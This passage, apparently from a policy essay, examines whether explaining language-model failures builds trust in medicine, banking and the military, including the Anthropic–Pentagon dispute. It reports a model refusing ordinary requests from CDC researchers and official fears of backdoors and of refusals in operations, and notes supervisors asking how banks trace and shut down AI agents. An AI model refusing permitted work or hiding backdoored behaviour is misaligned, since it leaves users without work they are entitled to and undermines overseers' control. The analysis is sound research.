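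The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but more recent evidence on urgency is not reassuring. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* summarises a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of sending the patient to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the low end would raise 10% to 29%.

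*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the ChatGPT Health study on other models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared exam-style questions with messages like those a patient might write, and argued that the test format contributes to the measured failures. It did not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. Both studies used written cases instead of members of the public, so they do not show whether people would now benefit more from a chatbot than Bean and colleagues' participants did.

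### Why people ask chatbots anyway

Many patients are willing to use AI chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The most common reason was getting information quickly, cited by 28% of all adults. A quarter used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and similar shares used them to understand test results, treatments or what a doctor had told them. Low cost was a reason for 22%, and 18% used chatbots because they felt uncomfortable talking about the subject.

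Most of these reasons have little to do with accuracy. Someone who cannot afford a doctor, or is too embarrassed to see one, may use a chatbot while doubting much of what it writes. They may also use it without trusting the company that runs it. Among people who used chatbots for health, 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with them. General attitudes to AI still matter, since 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned than excited.

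Nearly all users found the information helpful, with 47% rating it extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. Only 5% found it unhelpful. But people can judge whether an answer is quick and clear much more easily than whether it is right. The 15% of adults who used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor were asking for the kind of judgement that participants in the Oxford study got wrong more often than not. If a chatbot tells someone with a minor illness to rest, the person recovers and thinks well of it, but learns little about what it would advise in an emergency. An explanation of failure would have to reduce these users' trust on questions of urgency, despite their many good experiences with chatbots.

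### The FDA's independent-review test

US law gives explanation a formal role in deciding which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Since 2016, software that supports clinical decisions has not legally counted as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's judgement without directing it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Software that fails any of these criteria can still go on the market, but it counts as a device and the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective.

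The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January 2026 and is not binding. The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion state the software's purpose and the information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The output should give the clinician information about the particular patient, including anything missing from the record. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician has too little time for a review, and the FDA notes that people are more inclined to over-rely on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that a January 2026 update removed urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion but kept it for the fourth.

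Two of the FDA's examples show what it means by a "basis". In both, the software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks the approved treatments for a patient. The software for cancer drugs passes because the doctor can read the full study reports and see which studies most closely match the patient. The software for depression fails because the doctor can do neither. In these two cases the FDA asks for the evidence behind the recommendation, not an account of the program's inner workings. It goes further in a third example, where software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the doctor cannot tell which variables most influenced its recommendation.

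According to the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), an industry commentary, generative AI faces the same test as any other software. The FDA's guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" but does not single out language models. Whether a language model could pass seems to depend on how the developer has built it and what it is for. Suppose a model suggests options for treating high blood pressure, quotes the relevant passages of a named guideline and lists the facts it took from the patient's record. The doctor can check the quotations and facts against their sources and decide whether the guideline supports the advice. This is close to the example of the cancer drugs, and the doctor would not need to understand the model's computations.

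A general chatbot that answers from what it learned in training would have a much harder time satisfying the FDA. The agency wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the underlying data represent their patients, but a developer could hardly say which patients a large part of the internet represents. Study results are also less informative when the advice may change with the wording of the question, because doctors will word their questions differently from the researchers. The mammogram example poses a problem even for the model that quotes guidelines, because a language model can readily list the variables that supposedly influenced its advice, but the list may not match what actually produced it. The FDA could accept the quoted evidence as sufficient, but if it insisted on knowing the real influences, few language models would pass.

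The criterion concerns whether the software enables doctors to review its answer, but they may not do so. A trainee who asks a model because no colleague is available could have every source on the screen and still accept the answer without reading them. The FDA advises some developers to test whether users can carry out the review in practice. This would help, though people tend to be more careful in a test than at the end of a long shift.

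The exemption does give suppliers a reason to disclose information, as the fourth premise of the argument for explanation requires, because a supplier that explains its software well enough may avoid device regulation altogether. But the doctor's review then partly replaces the regulator's. If doctors cannot or do not carry it out, patients lose the regulator's check without gaining the doctor's. However, the FDA counts software that gives recommendations directly to patients as a device, although it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

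### The source-attributes rule

A second US rule requires disclosure more directly. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software, published a rule with new criteria for "decision support interventions" (ONC, 2024). Developers who supply predictive tools, including AI, as part of certified software must disclose details called source attributes, or informally a "model card". According to Healthcare Dive, certain users should be able to see what a tool is for, how to use it, how its developer maintains it, and its known risks and inappropriate uses. The requirement to show known risks and inappropriate uses comes close to a legal duty to disclose failure modes.

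The office has since proposed to abolish the model-card requirement. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the model-card requirement would end as soon as the final rule is published. On 26 August 2026, ASTP/ONC's page on the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, still described the removal as a proposal. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their existing disclosures up until the rule is final.

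Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, along with the White House's policy of deregulating AI, in proposing to drop the model card requirement. If clinicians had the model cards and did not benefit from them, that would be evidence against the idea that people can use such explanations. But the requirement took effect only at the end of 2024, which left about a year to demonstrate a benefit before the proposal. A model card may also be more useful to the hospital committee that buys a tool than to the doctor who uses it, and an assessment of clinical utility could easily miss that benefit.

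Suppliers would still have some reasons to disclose if the rule were abolished. A supplier that wants to avoid device regulation would still have to give clinicians much of the same information under the FDA's test. Hospitals could also demand it in their contracts, although small ones may lack the bargaining power to get it.

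## Why banks and their supervisors hold back

Banks also get their language models from suppliers, and they answer to supervisors who may ask how a model works. In a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial firms use AI mainly to make internal work more productive. The firms seem cautious about using it for critical business, especially dealings with customers. Explainability is the issue they raise most when they discuss AI with supervisors, according to an industry survey the paper cites.

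This fits the first premise better than the public surveys do, since bankers do seem to worry about not knowing how the models work. But a bank may also be satisfied with a model and still hold it back because the bank can't produce the evidence its supervisor expects. That bank needs an explanation that will pass the supervisor's examination, and such an explanation may not help anybody predict the model's errors.

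### The steps of model risk management

Model risk management is the set of rules a bank follows to document, validate and monitor its models. Supervisors wrote most of these rules for models that estimate quantities, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank might instead buy a language model to answer customers' questions about loans.

The bank first has to document the model's purpose, theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. It can write down the purpose and its own instructions to the model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think it may never learn how the supplier trained the model. Even when a supplier publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the bank will still struggle to predict from them what the model will do.

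Next, people who did not build the model validate it, normally before the bank first uses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says validation includes judging whether the design is sound and comparing the outputs with what happened. If a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 of them should default. A chatbot's advice on whether to repay a loan early has no such outcome to compare it with. Some statements in the advice do have right answers, such as the fee for early repayment, so the bank can validate part of the chatbot's work without the supplier's help.

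Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether it still performs as expected. A bank decides when to change a credit model it built itself, but the supplier of a bought language model may install a new version without any action by the bank. The validation results then apply to a model that is no longer in use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what should count as a change to an AI model.

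The 2011 US guidance also expected the business units that use a model to be able to question its assumptions when its outputs don't make sense. A loan officer would probably notice if a credit model gave a surgeon with no debts a 40% chance of default. But a wrong fee in a language model's well-written paragraph looks just like a right one, and the officer has no list of assumptions to question. Under the Federal Reserve's new guidance, the experts who challenge a model should also have enough influence to get it changed. Few banks could make a supplier change its language model, though any bank could stop using it.

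Supervisors disagree about what a bank should do when it cannot complete these steps for a bought model. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the output changes. Japan's supervisor accepts validation based on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and considers a bought model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it.

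In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Read literally, the Emirati rule would require those firms to stop using the models in question. The UK's principles, published in 2023, are milder. Under them, a lack of explainability is one factor that makes a model complex, and banks should understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users.

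### One refused loan

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish two properties that a bank might want in a model. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand its inner workings, and explainable to the extent that someone can explain its outputs. A small decision tree, a series of if-then questions, is interpretable because a clerk can follow it from the application to the refusal. But people can follow only about seven rules at once, by one estimate the paper cites, so most clerks could not follow a tree with hundreds of branches. An interpretable model is also explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable. The terms also cause confusion because the US standards institute NIST uses them roughly the other way round.

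Banks use post hoc explanations for models that nobody can interpret. These explanations account for an output after the model has produced it, without examining the model's internal workings. For example, a conventional, non-generative model might estimate each applicant's chance of default from income and debts alone, and the bank might refuse anyone whose estimated chance is above 12%. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000 has an estimated chance of 18%, so the bank refuses her.

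One common method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides the prediction among the inputs. The bank works out what the model would predict, on average, if it had only some of the applicant's details:

| Details used | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| None (the average applicant) | 6% |
| Income only | 9% |
| Debts only | 10% |
| Income and debts | 18% |

Adding her income first raises the prediction by 3 points, from 6% to 9%. Adding it after her debts raises the prediction by 8 points, from 10% to 18%. SHAP takes the average of the two, so income accounts for 5.5 points. Her debts add 4 points when they come first and 9 when they come second, so they account for 6.5 points. The two contributions add up to the 12 points that separate her from the average applicant.

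LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses a simple formula to approximate the model's predictions for people similar to a particular applicant. The bank invents many applicants who differ slightly from the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to those most like the real applicant. The formula might show that each extra £1,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by 0.8 points, and each £1,000 less debt lowers it by 0.5 points.

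A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as "You would have got the loan if you had earned £40,000". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this could suit ordinary customers better than a technical account. All three methods can explain a single decision, but a supervisor usually cares more about how the model treats applicants in general. Averaging SHAP values over many applicants gives some idea of that.

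The paper lists five limits of such techniques, and this applicant could run into all of them. One is that an explanation of one case may not hold for others. She needs to lower her risk by 6 points, which would take another £7,500 of income according to the LIME formula. But the formula describes the model only close to her present income, and the model refuses her until she earns £40,000. If the bank gave her the LIME figure, she could get a raise to £37,500, apply again and still be refused.

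There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. SHAP ranks the applicant's debts as the most important factor, while LIME gives £1,000 of income more weight than £1,000 of debt. Neither is wrong, because SHAP compares her with the average applicant and LIME measures the effect of small changes to her own figures, but a bank could choose whichever it preferred. Explanations can also be unstable, so that an applicant with almost the same income and debts receives a very different one. They can also misrepresent what the model did and still be plausible. If the model also used her postcode, an explanation that mentioned only income and debts would satisfy most people.

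### Why the methods do not carry over to generated advice

Suppose the applicant now asks the bank's chatbot how to improve her chances. It writes a paragraph advising her to repay her car loan early and giving the fee for this as 2%, when it is really 1%.

SHAP works best with a few inputs that mean something on their own, and with one output to divide among them. The chatbot's inputs are the tokens of her question, the bank's instructions and any documents the software supplies. Two inputs give SHAP four combinations to consider, as in the table above, but 200 tokens give 2<sup>200</sup>, which is more than 10<sup>60</sup>, so the bank could try only a tiny sample. Many of the combinations would be broken sentences that no customer would type. The output is also a problem, because the model chose each token of its paragraph based partly on the ones before it, and an explanation of the word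 "repay" may not explain the word "early".

LIME and counterfactuals compare a model's outputs for slightly different inputs. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a different paragraph after a change of wording could be due to chance. To test for this, the bank could run each version of the question 100 times and count how often the model recommends early repayment. If the model did so in 70 runs when the customer mentioned a car loan and in 20 when she mentioned a student loan, the bank would have useful evidence that the type of loan affects the recommendation. But this test reduces each paragraph to a yes-or-no answer, so the bank would learn nothing about the rest of the advice.

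None of this would explain the wrong fee. If the model picked up the 2% from its training data, deleting words from the customer's question one at a time will not show where the figure came from. Comparing the answer with the bank's price list would catch the error without any explanation. The bank might also prevent the error by giving the model the price list along with the question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, as a way to make outputs more reliable.

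As with medical advice, asking the model for its reasons may not help, because its account need not match what produced the answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore's observation that established methods for explaining generative AI's output are generally lacking. The second premise, that someone can find true explanations of failures, is therefore in some doubt for the uses banks are most cautious about.

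### Less explanation in return for other safeguards

Most guidelines call for more frequent and thorough scrutiny of riskier models, and a model's complexity counts towards its risk. An opaque model used for important work will therefore tend to get a high risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out the irony that explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. This makes some sense, because a bank should worry more about a model it does not understand. But if the extra scrutiny consists of questions that nobody can answer, the easiest option for the bank is not to use the model for important work.

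Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would still let banks use some opaque models under certain conditions. A developer would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, which is not always less accurate. If the complex model were clearly and significantly better and fell only a little short of the explainability standard, the supervisor could waive the shortfall. In return, the bank would frequently test whether the outputs stayed consistent, keep people in charge of important decisions, and install "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations.

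This would probably help conventional credit models more than language models. A bank can show that a credit model is better than its rivals by showing that it predicts defaults more accurately. Language models fall far short on explainability, and a bank would struggle to show that one gives better open-ended advice than the alternative.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat capital separately. Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital that can absorb losses, and some are allowed to use their own models to calculate how much they need. A model that underestimates risk would leave the bank with too little capital. They suggest limiting complex models to certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter "output floor" than the one in Basel III, the international capital rules. If the standard formula gives £100 million, the bank's model gives £60 million and the floor is 80% of the standard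 figure, the bank must hold £80 million, even if its model is right.

A floor of this kind limits the damage from an error even if nobody has explained or noticed it. It works because the supervisor knows that holding too much capital is expensive but rarely dangerous. Advice to customers has no similarly safe side to err on, since telling someone to repay a loan can be as harmful as telling them not to. The nearest equivalent is to restrict what the chatbot may do, for instance by letting it quote fees only from the price list.

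### US guidance in 2026

US supervisors at first left generative AI out of their new guidance on models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to determine the controls through its own governance. Even without the footnote, the guidance might not have covered a chatbot that writes advice, because it defines a model as a method for turning data into quantitative estimates.

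On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject. The 2021 edition had covered AI and called for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited this as an example for other supervisors seven months before the withdrawal. The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as practical ways to assess a model's design.

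Two opinion pieces in American Banker differed on what the exclusion meant. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concluded that bankers would have to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributed the exclusion to the speed of change and argued that generative AI might still need governance.

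The three agencies also said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In May, Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) still described this as a plan, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request since. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request, from the FDIC alone, about examinations of banks' information technology.

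Meanwhile, questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed in June. By October, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks placed on AI agents, whether they could trace an agent's decisions, and how they could shut one down. A bank could answer most of these questions without being able to explain how the model works.

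On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It calls these "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI in general. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework as the first specific to AI from a federal bank regulator, and notes that most of it concerns what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework creates no new requirements, so banks that were waiting for firm rules still don't have them, though they now have a better idea of what examiners will ask.

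The OCC suggests classifying uses of AI by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given the AI and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It says a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This removes part of the irony that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed, because complexity alone would no longer lead to a demand for explanation. However, explainability is still one of seven factors in the risk rating, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

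The framework also offers alternatives where the usual steps do not work for a purchased language model. Mayer Brown reports that a bank may document what the system is allowed to do in testable terms and treat anything outside those limits as a failure, even if the result looks reasonable. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC encourages validation tests for hallucinations and for different answers to similar prompts, and suggests that banks consider whether suppliers must give notice before making material changes to a model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover not only average performance but also rare events that could cause serious harm.

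With these measures, a bank would learn a good deal about when its chatbot fails, but little about why. They depend less on the supplier than a full explanation would, but the bank still needs a contract that gives it notice of changes and the right to test. Large banks, like large hospitals, are more likely to get such a contract.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A US bank cannot simply replace explanation with testing when it refuses someone credit, because it generally has to give the applicant its reasons in an "adverse action notice". The OCC scores explainability partly by whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for such a notice, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

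For the applicant above, the bank could turn the SHAP result into a reason such as "debts too high". If her debts did drive the decision, she knows what to work on, or, if she has no debts, that the bank has the wrong data. If they didn't, she may spend a year paying off debts that hardly mattered. A language model could easily write a reason for the notice that would probably read better than one based on SHAP, but the bank would need separate evidence that it was the real reason.

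Other jurisdictions also give customers ways to contest a decision. Singapore's principles for AI in finance, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, call on firms to let customers inquire about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and ask for a review. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A review can correct a wrong loan refusal even when nobody can explain the model's decision, if the reviewer assesses the application afresh and has the authority to approve it.

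## Why armed forces, lawmakers and suppliers hold back

Armed forces use language models for tasks with stakes ranging from a badly drafted report, which a staff officer can correct, to an air strike, which nobody can undo. The US armed forces already use the models for routine work on a very large scale. Most of the distrust concerns the more dangerous uses and who should decide whether a model is fit for them.

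### What the models do

Staff work has the lowest stakes and the best public record. The US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War, runs a platform called GenAI.mil where its personnel can use commercial chatbots. The platform grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million between its launch in December 2025 and June 2026 (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). It had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026) and more than 2 million in one week of September (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). It relied on Google's Gemini until ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

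These figures measure use rather than trust, and officials encourage personnel to use the platform. They are also weak evidence of quality. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an officer whose team builds such tools says one cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds and another cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, but he gives no error rates. Spending ten minutes checking each report would use up more than half the time saved on the reporting task.

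Much less is public about the use of AI in intelligence analysis and planning. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing by Harris and Cho on issues for Congress, says that the Department and national security agencies have reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. By May 2026 the Department had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies on its classified systems. There is no public information on how well any of them perform there.

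Targeting has the highest stakes and is the least documented. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military said humans made the final decisions. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's models supported US operations in the war. "Supported" could mean anything from summarising messages to proposing targets, so neither report establishes that a language model helped choose what to strike.

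### Why warranted trust is harder to establish

Trust in a system is warranted only if the people who depend on it can tell when it gets worse. A hospital can compare thousands of machine-written notes with recordings of the consultations, but an armed force may never have fought the opponent it is preparing for. Exercises are a poor substitute for combat because those playing the enemy usually belong to the same army.

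A real enemy also changes the inputs on purpose. A model that sorts reports of enemy vehicles might treat a warm engine as a sign that a vehicle is real. Once the enemy learns this, it can put heaters in its decoys, and the model will do badly even if it did well in last month's tests. This is why armed forces keep their test results secret. Secrecy also limits what explanation can do, because publishing how a military model fails would help anyone trying to make it fail.

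An analyst who receives 50 recommendations an hour has 72 seconds to read and decide on each. The FDA's concern about hurried clinicians would apply equally to a targeting cell, where a person may make every final decision but do little more than approve what the software proposes.

Finally, errors may go undiscovered. If a model mistakes a warehouse for an arms store and a strike destroys it, the evidence may be under rubble in enemy territory. Errors in staff work can stay hidden too. A software executive quoted by MeriTalk describes a hypothetical AI system that combines maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to predict which units will struggle over the next 60 days. His concern was secrecy, because the prediction would be more sensitive than any of the data behind it. But it would also be hard to check, because no source document contains it. If the commander sends spare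 parts to the units predicted to struggle and they cope, nobody will know whether the prediction was wrong or the parts prevented the problem.

### Who needs to know what

| Party | What they decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to act on an output | Signs, visible beforehand, that the model often gets this kind of case wrong |
| Commander with legal responsibility | Whether to use the system in an operation | How often it errs in similar conditions, what harm the errors do, and whether operators have time to check |
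| Legislature and public | Whether to fund, permit or restrict a use | What the systems do, who tested them, and which serious errors have come to light |
| Supplier | Whether to sell for a use, and what to fix | What customers do with the model and how it fails there |

A single explanation is unlikely to serve all four. The operator needs the details that would be most useful to an enemy. A legislator doesn't need most of those details, but does need assurance that someone independent has seen them. A legislature can hold closed hearings, but the public then has to trust the legislators.

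Lawmakers get much of their information from the department they are supposed to oversee. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress. A legislator reading such a report is as badly placed to spot omissions as a doctor reading a machine-written summary. If lawmakers cannot check a report, withholding money or permission may be their most sensible response, even if the system it describes works well.

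The supplier and the armed force each have part of the information needed to explain a failure. Anthropic trained Claude but cannot see what the Department's personnel ask the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department can see the questions and runs its own tests, but it did not train the model. They would have to cooperate to find out why Claude failed on a real task, but in 2026 they were litigating against each other.

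### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

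The trouble began that autumn, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, each for a different reason.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On 15 January 2026 he wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic was citing failures to persuade a customer to trust its model less, whereas the usual argument is that explaining failures builds trust.

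Anthropic's main objection to the use of Claude for surveillance was that AI permits kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which would be a failure of the model. Explaining Claude's errors could not remove the legal objection, and making Claude more accurate would strengthen it.

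Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered on 9 January that all the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he would not give a supplier a veto. He set a deadline for three days later. By this account, which the government did not dispute, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide what to do about Claude's failures than about how it fails.

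The Department has a serious argument for its position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, objects that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could hardly base a plan on a tool with that condition. Anthropic replied that the Department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the change.

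On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Department to exclude it from military contracts. In a four-page memo supporting the designation, Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might hide biases or backdoors. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

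The evidence in the California case contradicted much of the memo. Once Claude is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only factor specific to Anthropic. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The court noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here".

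A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law that defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model, could in theory supply updates, and had restricted what it would do.

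The evidence for this fear was modest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that the Department feared deaths if Claude refused during an operation. The California court had also described the refusals. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach", while one of her colleagues called the model "a fundamental black box".

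A customer may regard a refusal as a failure even when the supplier regards it as a safeguard. Information about failure could help with this part of the dispute. The Department could put thousands of realistic requests to Claude and count the refusals without Anthropic's help. A deployed model does not change, so the results would remain valid for that version, and the Department could decline any replacement that did worse. Testing would therefore address most of the fear of a hidden change. It could still miss a refusal in a situation no tester had thought of, but the same is true of the models that replaced Claude.

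The case may also affect how frank other suppliers are. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had "never raised" such concerns. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the designation was made because Anthropic refused a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. If so, a supplier could safely publish its model's weaknesses as long as it signed the contract. But the California court found that the government was punishing criticism. A supplier that has read both rulings might well keep its doubts to itself, which would weaken the premise that those who hold the information will disclose it.

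Under the two rulings, one designation is permanently blocked and the other is in force for now, so the Department can go on removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic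 was "definitely" still a risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exceptions in the court record.

### Experiments on people and models

The opposite danger is that military personnel accept advice they should question. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and most then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said this adviser was. Participants could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The bias levelled off among people who knew the most.

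This result counts against the idea that more knowledge steadily brings trust closer to what a system deserves. A short briefing might move soldiers from too little trust to too much. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants' level of knowledge, so the result cannot show what a briefing would do. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake, and the AI advised them on aircraft rather than writing text. A trained crew using a language model could behave quite differently.

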